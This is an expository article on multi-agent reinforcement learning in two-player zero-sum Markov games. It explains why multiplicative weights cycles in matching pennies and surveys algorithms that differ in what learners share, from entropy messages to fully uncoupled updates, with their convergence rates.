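# What multi-agent reinforcement learners must share to reach equilibrium

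## What a fully independent learner is, and why learning together can fail

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several programs that learn by trial and error in the same environment. A single learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards whatever earns more. The theory behind this assumes a stationary environment, one whose rules don't change during learning. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), a review of the field, points out that other learners break this assumption. They adapt too, so each learner's problem changes whenever another one improves.

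The usual goal for such a group is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Researchers have proved that quite a few algorithms reach one, but many of the proofs rely on the learners sharing something, such as a timetable for their updates or a random number. To judge whether the sharing matters, we need to define precisely what a learner that shares nothing is.

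### The game and its equilibrium

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has a set of states. In each state all players act at once, each collects a reward, and the joint action sets the odds of the next state. Much of the theory concerns two players with exactly opposed interests, the zero-sum case. Write $r(s,a,b)$ for what player 2 pays player 1 when they choose actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, and let a discount factor $\gamma<1$ make later rewards count for less. A policy $x$ gives player 1 a probability distribution $x^s$ over actions in every state, and $y$ does the same for player 2. The value function is the discounted total that player 1 can expect from state $s$ onwards:

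$$V^s_{x,y}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\;\Big|\;s_1=s\Big].$$

The Q-function fixes the first pair of actions and lets the policies take over afterwards:

$$Q^s_{x,y}(a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{s'}_{x,y}\big].$$

In any one state, $Q$ is a table with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2. A game with a single state and no future is just one such table, called a matrix game.

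A pair $(x_\star,y_\star)$ is a Nash equilibrium if $V^s_{x,y_\star}\le V^s_{x_\star,y_\star}\le V^s_{x_\star,y}$ for every state and every alternative $x$ or $y$. The duality gap measures how far a pair is from that:

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y)=\max_s\Big(\max_{x'}V^s_{x',y}-\min_{y'}V^s_{x,y'}\Big).$$

The expression inside the bracket is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The terms for their current rewards cancel because one player's reward is the other's loss. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. It is also called the exploitability gap or the Nash gap.

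Matching pennies is the smallest useful example. Each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins match and loses 1 to the mismatcher if they don't. If the matcher plays heads with probability $p$ and the mismatcher with probability $q$, the matcher's expected payoff per round is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. A best response would earn the matcher $|2q-1|$ and the mismatcher $|2p-1|$, so the gap is $|2p-1|+|2q-1|$. It is zero only when $p=q=\tfrac{1}{2}$, which is therefore the only equilibrium.

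In a game with several states, the payoffs in one state can depend on how the players act in another. Suppose the coin game has a low-stakes and a high-stakes state, and a match leads to the high-stakes one. A match in the low-stakes state is then worth $1+\gamma V^{\text{high}}$. If the mismatcher starts playing worse in the high-stakes state, $V^{\text{high}}$ rises, and the low-stakes payoff table changes even though neither player has changed their low-stakes policy. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, identify this change in the payoff table as the main new difficulty in moving from matrix games to Markov games. But learning together can already fail in the single-state game.

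### Matching pennies, round by round

Multiplicative weights is a standard learning rule. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\varepsilon u)$, where $u$ is what that action would have earned and $\varepsilon$ is a step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It is a no-regret rule, meaning that with a step size suited to the number of rounds, the player's average reward approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight, whatever the opponent does.

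The matcher starts at $p=0.6$ and the mismatcher at $q=0.5$, with $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$. In round 1 the mismatcher is equally likely to show heads or tails, so both options earn the matcher 0 and $p$ doesn't change. The matcher is more likely to show heads, so heads earns the mismatcher $-0.2$ and tails earns it $+0.2$. The mismatcher's two weights become $0.5e^{-0.1}\approx0.452$ and $0.5e^{0.1}\approx0.553$, and $q$ falls to $0.450$.

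Now the matcher has a reason to move. Against $q=0.450$, heads earns about $-0.1$ and tails $+0.1$. The weights become $0.6e^{-0.05}\approx0.571$ and $0.4e^{0.05}\approx0.420$, which gives $p\approx0.576$. Meanwhile the mismatcher, still responding to the matcher's old lean, goes down to $0.401$. Carrying on in the same way gives:

| Round | Matcher's $p$ | Mismatcher's $q$ | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
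| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.365 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.297 | 0.510 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.573 | 0.778 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 0.845 | 0.530 | 0.75 |

By round 15 the pair has circled the equilibrium once. The mismatcher is back near one half, but the matcher is at 0.845 instead of 0.600, and the gap has nearly quadrupled. Each update was reasonable on its own, because it moved the player towards the action with the higher expected reward against the opponent's current policy. But it also changed the policy the opponent was responding to.

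The log-odds $a=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ show why play drifts outward. One round of multiplicative weights adds $2\varepsilon(2q-1)$ to $a$ and subtracts $2\varepsilon(2p-1)$ from $b$. The function $F=-\ln\big[p(1-p)q(1-q)\big]$ is smallest at the equilibrium, and its gradient in the $(a,b)$ plane is $(2p-1,\,2q-1)$, which is perpendicular to the step. So every update moves along the tangent to a level curve of $F$. These curves are convex loops around the centre, so a step along the tangent lands outside the loop. The size of $\varepsilon$ only changes how fast this happens.

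With infinitely small steps, the players would stay on their loop forever. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a general version of this for a broad family of learning rules in zero-sum games. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different rules from the family. For finite steps, Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, showed that a distance-like quantity of the same kind as $F$ never falls, and that it rises each round by the variance of the payoffs across a player's actions, up to constants. If the equilibrium mixes all actions and play starts anywhere else, then for any positive threshold there is a round after which, in every round, at least one action has a probability below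 that threshold.

Shrinking the steps does not obviously help. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, found that players still move away from equilibrium when they use different and even decreasing step sizes. The result is more extreme when each player updates on the opponent's sampled coin instead of the underlying probabilities. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that with fixed learning rates these players end up playing pure strategies with probability 1 in the limit, which in matching pennies is as far from equilibrium as possible.

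The averages look much better. Over the first 14 rounds the matcher's mean probability of heads is 0.496 and the mismatcher's is 0.546. This is no accident, because the matcher's log-odds are a running tally of the mismatcher's deviations from one half. Summing the updates over $T$ rounds gives

$$\bar q-\tfrac12=\frac{a_{T+1}-a_1}{4\varepsilon T}.$$

The average can stay away from one half only if the log-odds grow in proportion to time. In matching pennies they grow roughly like $\sqrt T$, because each turn of the spiral adds a bounded amount to $F$ and wider turns take longer, so the average approaches one half. Convergence is harder to prove for zero-sum games in general. Cheung notes that the textbook proof needs a step size tuned to a known finishing time, and that with a constant step it only bounds the average regret by a term of order $\varepsilon$. *Fast and Furious Learning in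 Zero-Sum Games* shows that under gradient descent in two-action zero-sum games, the time averages converge to exact equilibrium values even with fixed learning rates.

### What the players see, and what counts as converging

In the example, both players learned after each round what heads and tails would each have earned. This is called full-information feedback, or often gradient feedback in papers on last-iterate convergence. Under bandit feedback, a player learns only the reward of the action it took, a setting that *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes as "more realistic and much harder". A matcher who showed heads and won 1 must then estimate what tails would have earned, typically by dividing each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it. These estimates are very noisy for rarely used actions. EXP3 is the standard bandit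 relative of multiplicative weights, and two copies of it playing each other do not converge either, according to the comparison in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023).

"Full information" sometimes means much more than this. In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024), it means that each player knows both payoff matrices and observes the opponent's mixed strategy.

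Three meanings of "the learners converge" are in common use. Let $(x_t,y_t)$ be the policies in round $t$.

- Last-iterate convergence means that $\mathrm{gap}(x_T,y_T)\to0$: the policies the players are actually using approach equilibrium.
- Best-iterate convergence means that $\frac1T\sum_{t\le T}\mathrm{gap}(x_t,y_t)\to0$. Some round must then have a gap no larger than this mean, hence the name, but play can still wander off now and again.
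- Average-iterate convergence means that $\mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T)\to0$, where the bars stand for averages over all past policies.

In matrix games, each of these implies the next. The last implication holds because the gap is a convex function of the two policies, so the gap of an average is at most the average of the gaps. The pennies players satisfy only the weakest version.

The average policy is good enough for someone who wants to compute an equilibrium of a small game. Averaging is harder to justify in a Markov game, because the value is no longer convex in one policy and concave in the other. Wei and colleagues give this as their reason for aiming for convergence of the last iterate. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) raises the practical objection that it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks. A good average policy that nobody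 ever plays is also of little use to a player for whom the result of each round matters.

### Rational and convergent learners

Bowling and Veloso (2001) proposed two properties that a learner should have when learning alongside others, in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*. A learner is rational if its policy converges to a best response whenever the opponent's policy converges to a stationary one. It is convergent if the policies reach a Nash equilibrium when every player uses its algorithm.

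A learner can meet one of these demands without the other. Against a mismatcher who keeps showing heads 70% of the time, multiplicative weights drifts to always showing heads and earns an average of 0.4 a round, so it is rational, but against a copy of itself it spirals instead of converging. Minimax-Q, an early extension of Q-learning to zero-sum games, converges under suitable conditions but is not rational. It learns the minimax policy, which is the safest against the worst opponent, and keeps playing it however weak the actual opponent is. Against the 70% mismatcher it would keep flipping a fair coin and earn nothing on average. Bowling and Veloso's own algorithm, WoLF, learns quickly while losing and slowly while winning. They proved it rational, but their evidence that it converges was experimental.

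Wei and colleagues show that if a learner cannot see its opponent's actions, convergence implies rationality, meaning that it learns a best response to a fixed opponent, with little extra argument. If the opponent plays a fixed policy $y$, we can build a second game in which the opponent has only one action in each state. That action draws $b$ from $y^s$, unseen by the learner, and applies the consequences of $b$. The learner sees only states, its own actions and its own rewards, so it receives the same stream of data in both games and behaves identically. The opponent in the second game has nothing to decide, so it counts as running the algorithm too, and the convergence guarantee applies. The learner therefore converges to an equilibrium policy of the second game, which is a best response to $y$ because the opponent there has no choices.

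The argument requires the learner's guarantee to cover the second game, so any assumptions its proof makes about how states follow one another must hold there too. The argument considers an opponent who is stationary from the start, whereas Bowling and Veloso also require a best response to one who becomes stationary only in the limit. The learner must also be unable to observe $b$, because a player who observes it can tell the two games apart and may treat them differently.

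### Grades of independence

That argument used the word "learner" in a rather strict sense, and the literature has several looser ones. It helps to fix three grades.

An uncoupled learner does not use the other players' payoff functions. It may still watch what they do. This is the original meaning, from Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, who remark that what others do is much easier to observe than why they do it. (Their title announces an impossibility theorem for general games. Zero-sum games can escape it, partly because a player who knows that the game is zero-sum can read the opponent's payoffs off its own.)

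A payoff-based learner is uncoupled and sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. The pennies players are not payoff-based, because they also learn what the action they did not take would have earned. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, call payoff-based rules "radically uncoupled" and point out that a player using one need not even know that an opponent exists. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, calls the same rules "completely uncoupled".

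A fully independent learner is payoff-based, exchanges no messages, shares no random seed, and has no schedule or role agreed with the other learners. The conditions beyond being payoff-based matter because an algorithm can coordinate two players even when neither sees the other's actions.

Authors use "uncoupled" and "decentralised" for different grades, so the word in an abstract settles very little:

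| Term | Used by | Opponent's actions | Other sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | Hart and Mas-Colell | May be visible | Not part of the definition |
| Radically uncoupled | Foster and Young | Hidden | Not part of the definition |
| Uncoupled | Fiegel and colleagues | Hidden | No messages, but one algorithm uses a common random draw |
| Uncoupled | Cai and colleagues | Hidden | No messages and no shared randomness |
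| Decentralised | Wei and colleagues | Hidden | A joint timetable for collecting data |

"Decentralised" also has an older use. Hart and Mas-Colell's condition is the weakest of the three grades, and they mention that the economist Leonid Hurwicz applied the term to its counterpart in mechanism design.

### How information gets from one learner to another

Six channels cover the cases that come up in practice.

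- Players can send messages. In one algorithm that Cai and colleagues set out to improve on, each player must tell the other its policy's entropy, a single number that measures how random the policy is.
- They can observe each other's actions. With bandit feedback this is worth a lot, because a player who sees both moves and the reward can estimate the payoff table entry by entry.
- They can hold a shared seed. Fiegel and colleagues have both players start from one random number, which then determines for both at once which rounds are for exploring and which are for playing the current best guess.
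- They can follow an agreed schedule. When the players in Wei and colleagues' algorithm have to learn from experience, both hold their policies fixed for a block of $L$ steps while they gather data. In other algorithms one player learns faster than the other, or waits its turn. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, count all of this as implicit coordination.
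- They can have common parameters: the same step sizes, the same planned number of rounds, or the same advance knowledge of the game, such as a bound on how long it takes to revisit a state.
- The rewards themselves carry information, since each player's reward depends on what the other one did.

The definition of a fully independent learner rules out the first four. Common parameters are harder to classify. Two copies of one program with the same step size share something, but nobody would normally call that communication. Common parameters can still come close to coordination. Chen and colleagues designed their method to need no coordination, but the version for Markov games has an inner loop in which the value estimates stay frozen, and both players go through it in step. Somebody has to choose the loop's length for both players, and one could fairly call that a small agreed schedule.

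Players can communicate through their rewards, and this channel can't be closed because they need the rewards to learn. In matching pennies, a matcher who knows the rules, shows heads and loses can tell that the opponent showed tails, even if the opponent's coin is hidden. A mismatcher could therefore send a message over several rounds by choosing heads for a 1 and tails for a 0, but this would make its play predictable, and a matcher who noticed could exploit it. Noisy rewards, or ignorance of the payoff table, make the signal harder to read but don't remove it. Fiegel and colleagues concede that this makes a complete mathematical ban on communication hard to write down. When they prove a limit on what uncoupled learners can do, they instead assume that the learner never observes the opponent's sampled action.

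### Self-play, where sharing costs nothing

Much of the practical success of multi-agent learning comes from self-play. Cai and colleagues use the term for a setting in which every player runs the same single-agent algorithm against the others, and they cite the Go program AlphaGo and an AI for the board game Stratego as examples. Chen and colleagues use it for a stronger condition, in which one party can control all the players and train them centrally. The two usually go together, since whoever trains a Go program controls both players.

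Such an operator can easily provide every channel. Both policies are in the memory of one program, so "sending" an entropy value means reading a variable. Both players can draw from the same random number generator. The schedule is the order of the lines in a loop, and the common parameters are in a configuration file. Trust is not a problem either, because neither player has an owner who would profit from cheating the other. If the aim is just to compute an equilibrium, needing all six channels is not a disadvantage, and the faster algorithm should be the better choice.

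Sharing is harder when learners have separate owners, such as two trading firms whose programs meet in the same market. Entropy messages require a connection and a common format, reveal something about a firm's strategy to its competitor, and are only as reliable as the sender is honest. A shared seed needs a source that both firms accept. A schedule may oblige a firm to keep a losing policy until the block ends, and if the method requires one slow learner and one fast one, one of the firms has to be the slow learner. Wei and colleagues use a market to explain why they want an algorithm that is both rational and convergent. A regulator may be able to recommend a method to traders but unable to force them to use it. If all of them follow the recommendation, the market reaches equilibrium, and a trader who follows it while the rest keep fixed policies still ends up with a best response. This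 guarantee does not hold against rivals who keep changing their policies, and Wei and colleagues note that the obvious stronger guarantee, no regret against an arbitrary opponent in a Markov game, is computationally hard to achieve.

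## Two-player zero-sum games: exchanging entropy values

The entropy of a policy $x$, a measure of its randomness, is

$$H(x)=-\sum_a x(a)\ln x(a).$$

A policy that always picks the same action has entropy 0. One that picks between two actions with equal probability has entropy $\ln 2\approx0.693$, the maximum for two actions. Some fast algorithms for zero-sum Markov games have each player send its policy's entropy to the other, because they give the players a bonus for randomness. In matching pennies, this bonus helps the players' policies converge instead of spiraling.

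### A bonus for randomness

Take a matrix game in which player 1 receives $x^\top A y$ from player 2. Entropy regularisation adds $\tau$ times a player's entropy to that player's objective, where $\tau>0$ sets the size of the bonus. To keep the game zero-sum, one player's bonus has to be the other's loss, so the regularised game is

$$\max_x\min_y\;\; x^\top A y+\tau H(x)-\tau H(y).$$

Its solution is the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who see their payoffs through random noise. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, note that for any $\tau>0$ there is exactly one such equilibrium, and that it satisfies

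$$x(a)\propto\exp\big([Ay]_a/\tau\big),\qquad y(b)\propto\exp\big(-[A^\top x]_b/\tau\big).$$

Each player favours actions with higher payoffs but gives every action some probability. As $\tau$ shrinks, both players' strategies get closer to ordinary best responses.

In matching pennies the bonus doesn't move the equilibrium, because flipping a fair coin is already the most random policy. Suppose instead that a match on heads pays the matcher 3. At the Nash equilibrium, both players then show heads with probability $\tfrac13$. At the quantal response equilibrium with $\tau=0.1$, the probability of heads is about 0.346 for the matcher and 0.323 for the mismatcher, and the duality gap in the original game is about 0.05. With $\tau=1$ the probabilities are 0.466 and 0.311, and the gap is 0.31. In any matrix game the gap is at most $\tau(\ln|\mathcal A|+\ln|\mathcal B|)$, where $|\mathcal A|$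 and $|\mathcal B|$ are the numbers of actions, so we can make the gap as small as we like by lowering $\tau$.

The log-odds $a$ and $b$ from matching pennies show what the bonus does to the dynamics. Write $\eta$ for the step size, as these papers do. One round of regularised multiplicative weights gives

$$a\leftarrow(1-\eta\tau)\,a+2\eta(2q-1),\qquad b\leftarrow(1-\eta\tau)\,b-2\eta(2p-1).$$

Without the bonus, each step ran along the tangent to a level curve of $F$ and so landed slightly outside it. With the bonus, the factor $1-\eta\tau$ pulls both log-odds towards zero, the centre, where both coins are fair. If the steps are infinitely small, $F$ falls until play reaches the centre. Finite steps also cause an outward drift of order $\eta^2$ per round, while the pull is of order $\eta\tau$, so $\eta$ has to be small compared with $\tau$. Close to the centre of matching pennies, the exact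 condition is $\eta<2\tau/(1+\tau^2)$, or about 0.198 for $\tau=0.1$. With the step size of $\tfrac12$ from the earlier table, play would still spiral outwards.

Such small steps make learning slow. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, a survey by Cen and Chi (2023), reports that regularisation alone needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds to reach a duality gap of $\epsilon$. A method that also predicts the opponent needs about $1/\epsilon$.

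### Predicting the next payoffs

The ideal update would respond to the policy that the opponent is about to play instead of the one it has just played. Cen, Wei and Chi prove that this imaginary rule shrinks the distance to the quantal response equilibrium by a factor $1-\eta\tau$ per round, for any step size up to $1/\tau$. No player can observe the future, but last round's payoffs are a reasonable forecast of the next ones. Optimistic multiplicative weights uses them in this way. Each player keeps a main policy $x_t$ and a predicted policy $\hat x_t$, and plays the predicted one:

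$$\hat x_{t+1}(a)\propto x_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta[A\hat y_t]_a\big),$$

$$x_{t+1}(a)\propto x_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta[A\hat y_{t+1}]_a\big).$$

The first line uses the payoffs from the previous round. Both players then play their predicted policies. Player 1 observes the new payoffs $A\hat y_{t+1}$ and uses them to correct its main policy in the second line, and Player 2 does the same with $-A^\top\hat x$.

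In matching pennies with $\tau=0.1$, the largest step that the theorem allows is $\eta=0.25$. At that step size, near the centre, regularised updates without prediction still increase the distance from equilibrium by about 0.7% per round, whereas updates with prediction halve it about every eleven rounds.

The general theorem shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium policies to the current ones, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, falls at least as fast as $(1-\eta\tau)^t$. To reach a Nash equilibrium of the original game to within $\epsilon$, one sets $\tau=\frac{\epsilon/4}{\ln|\mathcal A|+\ln|\mathcal B|}$ and runs for a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. If each player has two actions and starts from a uniform policy, and payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after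 about 28,000 rounds.

The players share very little. Each needs only its own payoff vector, which lists what each of its actions would have earned, and doesn't see the opponent's moves. They use the same step size, but Cen, Wei and Chi show that the proof still holds if they choose different values of $\tau$. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* points out a weakness in the guarantee. It covers only the final round, and $\tau$ has to be chosen to suit the final accuracy or the number of rounds. Players could trivially match it by running any no-regret rule for $T-1$ rounds and then playing the average policy in round $T$. Shrinking $\tau$ over time gives a guarantee for every round, but the best known rate is then slower, about $T^{-1/4}$, even when players see full payoff vectors.

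### Where the entropy value comes in

In a matrix game, player 1 never needs to know $H(y)$. The term $-\tau H(y)$ is in player 1's objective, but it does not depend on player 1's choice of $x$, so it does not affect the update.

This changes once the game has several states. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, run the optimistic update in every state at once, with the Q-function as the payoff table. The table depends on what the successor states are worth, so the players must also learn values. After each policy update they compute

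$$Q^s_{t+1}(a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V^{s'}_t\big],$$

$$V^s_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)V^s_t+\alpha\Big[(\hat x^s_{t+1})^\top Q^s_{t+1}\hat y^s_{t+1}+\tau H(\hat x^s_{t+1})-\tau H(\hat y^s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The value step $\alpha=\eta\tau$ is smaller than the policy step $\eta$, so the payoff tables change slowly enough for the policies to keep up.

Player 1 can compute every term in the bracket alone except the last, player 2's entropy. The first term is player 1's own policy multiplied by its own payoff vector, and player 1 knows its own entropy. Player 2's entropy now matters because player 1's actions influence which state comes next, and the regularised game subtracts more from player 1's payoff in states where player 2 plays more randomly.

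Payoff vectors do not in general reveal this entropy, so a player who needs it has to get it from the opponent. For example, a mismatcher might be able to show tails with either hand, with no effect on the payoffs. The policies (heads 0.5, left tails 0.5) and (heads 0.5, left tails 0.25, right tails 0.25) then give the matcher identical payoff vectors, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

Cen and colleagues concede in their closing discussion that each player has to tell the other how random its policy currently is, and that this "prevents the proposed method from being fully decentralized". They leave open whether value learning could do without the entropy information. The 2021 method for Markov games contains the same entropy term. It solves a regularised matrix game in each state almost to convergence before it updates the values, and the new value includes both players' entropies.

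### Why a small error is still a problem

Suppose $\tau=0.1$ and player 2's policy in some state is $(0.9,\,0.1)$. Its entropy is

$$-0.9\ln0.9-0.1\ln0.1\approx0.325,$$

so the value update should subtract about 0.033. If player 1 leaves the term out, it overvalues the state by 0.033 for every step spent there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant error per step adds up to ten times its size, so if player 2 is equally random everywhere, the total is about 0.33. Rewards between 0 and 1 make values range from 0 to 10, so this is a modest error. It also shrinks in proportion to $\tau$, and it is never larger than $\tau\ln|\mathcal B|/(1-\gamma)$, which is within the error that regularisation introduces anyway. It is natural to ask why the players can't just ignore it.

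An error that was the same in all states would not affect the policies, because it would add the same amount to every entry of a payoff table, and rescaling the probabilities would remove it. But player 2's randomness usually varies from state to state. Suppose $\tau=0.1$, and one action of player 1 leads permanently to a state where player 2 plays $(0.9,\,0.1)$, while another leads permanently to a state where player 2 flips a fair coin. Without the entropy terms, player 1 overrates the second state by 0.37 compared with the first, which after discounting changes the payoff comparison by 0.33. A quantal response depends on payoffs divided by $\tau$, so this changes player 1's log-odds by 3.3, a factor of about 27 in the odds. With $\tau=0.01$, the payoff error is ten times smaller, but so is $\tau$, and the log-odds still change by 3.3. The bias in the policies can therefore persist even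 as $\tau$ and the bias in the values go to zero.

That alone doesn't ruin the final result, since a policy can differ a lot from the equilibrium one and still lose only an amount of order $\tau$. But it makes the convergence proof harder, because the proof tracks the distance between policies. A second difficulty arises if each player counts its own entropy but not the other's. Player 1's values are then too high and player 2's version of the same values is too low, so the players use different payoff tables and the game they are learning is no longer zero-sum. Convergence proofs of this kind need the players' interaction terms to cancel, which happens only if both players use the same table.

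Both players could leave out both entropies. Their tables would agree again, but the values would no longer converge to those of the regularised game that the policies are solving. Cen and colleagues' proof depends on the policies and values approaching the same regularised solution, so it wouldn't apply here.

### One number per state

Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Sample Efficient Stochastic Policy Extragradient Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Game*, adapted the 2021 method to players who must learn from experience, and they call the result "fully decentralized". They had good reason to see this as progress, because in their account of the earlier method, a player has to request its payoff vector from its opponent, who computes it by multiplying a shared Q-table by the opponent's own policy. Chen, Ma and Zhou replace these requests with estimates. Both players hold their policies fixed for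 a batch of steps, with a little extra randomness mixed in so that every action gets tried. Each player then averages the rewards that followed each of its own actions, without seeing the other's moves.

At the end of each outer iteration, the players update their values using an average of observed rewards and next-state values, plus $\tau$ times the entropy of player 1's policy, minus $\tau$ times the entropy of player 2's. The average comes from data that both players can see, but the entropies do not, so each player has to tell the other the entropy of its policy. Cai and colleagues therefore class the algorithm as coupled.

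Both descriptions have some basis. Chen, Ma and Zhou use "private" to mean that players don't reveal sensitive information such as actions or policies, and an entropy value is neither. The players also communicate very little. They exchange one number per state in each outer iteration, and the number of outer iterations grows only logarithmically with the accuracy. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a target gap of 0.01, the method needs roughly 65 outer iterations, up to a constant factor. Cen and colleagues' method needs the numbers in every round.

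But an entropy value can reveal a lot about a policy. With two actions, an entropy of 0.325 means that the policy is either $(0.9,\,0.1)$ or $(0.1,\,0.9)$, and a few rewards would usually be enough to tell which. With more actions, the policy is harder to infer. The convergence theorem also assumes honest reports, but a player could lie. If player 2 plays $(0.9,\,0.1)$ in a state but reports the entropy of a fair coin, player 1 undervalues the state by 0.037 per step and may avoid it.

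Besides entropy values, the players must share a batch schedule, because both must freeze their policies for the same steps. The required batch length depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades and how often play visits the rarest state, so choosing it requires some prior knowledge of the game. Under these conditions, the algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-5.5}$ samples to reach a duality gap of $\epsilon$.

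### Learning values without the entropies

Cai and colleagues answered the open question in 2023. They kept the bonus in the policy update and removed both entropies from the value update. They worked with bandit feedback throughout.

Their first algorithm handles matrix games. It treats payoffs as losses $\sigma_t$ between 0 and 1, so player 1 wants small numbers. In each round player 1 does the following:

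1. It draws an action $a_t$ from $x_t$ and observes the loss $\sigma_t$.
2. It estimates the loss of every action as
$$g_t(a)=\frac{\mathbf 1[a_t=a]\,\sigma_t}{x_t(a)+\beta_t}+\tau_t\ln x_t(a).$$
3. It makes a multiplicative-weights step of size $\eta_t$ with these estimates, while keeping each probability above a floor of $1/(|\mathcal A|t^2)$, or its counterpart for the next round.

The small number $\beta_t$ in the denominator keeps the estimates for rare actions from becoming very large. If player 1 has policy $(0.9,\,0.1)$, takes the rare action and loses 1, the estimate with $\beta_t=0.1$ is 5 instead of 10. This understates the loss on average but makes the estimate much less noisy. The logarithm is the entropy bonus. With $\tau_t=0.1$, it lowers the apparent loss of the rare action by 0.23 and that of the common one by only 0.01, which pulls the policy back towards uniform. Player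 1 can compute everything in the formula from its own policy and loss.

The three parameters shrink as $\tau_t=t^{-1/8}$, $\beta_t=t^{-3/8}$ and $\eta_t=t^{-5/8}$, so the regularised equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium at a rate of $t^{-1/8}$. Up to logarithms, the divergence between the regularised equilibrium and the current policies has error terms of order $\beta_t/\tau_t$, $\eta_t/\beta_t$ and $1/(t\eta_t\tau_t)$, which all equal $t^{-1/4}$. The duality gap scales with the square root of the divergence, so it also shrinks as $t^{-1/8}$. This bound holds with high probability in every round, and the players don't need to know in advance how long play will last. It was the first finite-time rate for last-iterate convergence in this setting. Different parameters give a rate of $t^{-1/6}$ for the expected gap.

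The second algorithm extends this to Markov games that are irreducible: whatever policies the players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some $L$. Each player runs a copy of the first algorithm in every state and updates only the copy for the current state, with step sizes that depend on how often it has been there. In place of the immediate loss, the copy uses $\sigma_t+\gamma V^{s_{t+1}}_t$, the loss plus the discounted value of the next state. The value update becomes

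$$V^{s_t}_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)V^{s_t}_t+\alpha\big(\sigma_t+\gamma V^{s_{t+1}}_t\big).$$

This is local, because a player needs only the reward, the next state and its own stored values. It also prevents the players' value tables from disagreeing if they start from the same values and use the same formula for $\alpha$. In a zero-sum game both players know $\sigma_t$, since one player's loss is the other's gain, and both see the states, so they compute identical tables without exchanging entropy values or any other messages.

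The remaining problem is that the policies earn a bonus that the values leave out, a mismatch Cai and colleagues call "unprecedented in earlier studies". They handle it by comparing the values directly with those of the original game. The missing bonus then adds an error of order $\tau$, which discounting keeps from building up because each update passes on only a fraction $\gamma$ of the old error. Since $\tau$ shrinks over time, the values converge to those of the original game.

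The drawback is slow convergence. When the values change by $\alpha$, the regularised equilibrium can move by about $\alpha/\tau$. The policies move towards it at a rate of only $\eta\tau$, so they lag behind by about $\alpha/(\eta\tau^2)$, and $\alpha$ has to shrink much faster than $\eta$ to keep this lag small. Balancing all the errors makes the exponent of $\alpha$ nine times that of $\tau$. But $\alpha$ must shrink more slowly than $1/n$ after $n$ visits, so the exponent of $\tau$, and therefore that of the convergence rate, stays just below $\tfrac19$. The theorem gives a rate of $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any $\nu>0$ (the paper writes $\varepsilon$ for $\nu$). The bound also contains a factor $L^{2+1/\nu}$, which becomes very large when $\nu$ is small. For $L=10$, this factor is a thousand when $\nu=1$ and a trillion when $\nu=0.1$.

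### When some states are hard to reach

Without irreducibility, play may settle into a few states and leave the players with no data about the rest. Cai and colleagues' third algorithm therefore adds an incentive to explore. Player 1 subtracts an allowance from each state's estimated loss, and subtracts more for states it has visited less, which makes unfamiliar states more attractive. Player 2 adds an allowance instead, because it wants player 1's losses to be large. The two players' value tables therefore differ, and part of the proof shows that they rarely differ by much along the path of play.

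One can't hope for a small duality gap here, because the gap looks at the worst state and the players may never go there. Cai and colleagues introduce a weaker notion, path convergence. Let $Q_\star$ be the Q-function at equilibrium. With player 1 as the one who receives the payoffs, the measure is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\max_x x^\top Q^{s_t}_\star y^{s_t}_t-\min_y\,(x^{s_t}_t)^\top Q^{s_t}_\star y\Big).$$

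Each term is the duality gap of the matrix game in the players' current state, assuming both play an equilibrium from the next step onwards. Path convergence means that the average of these terms goes to zero.

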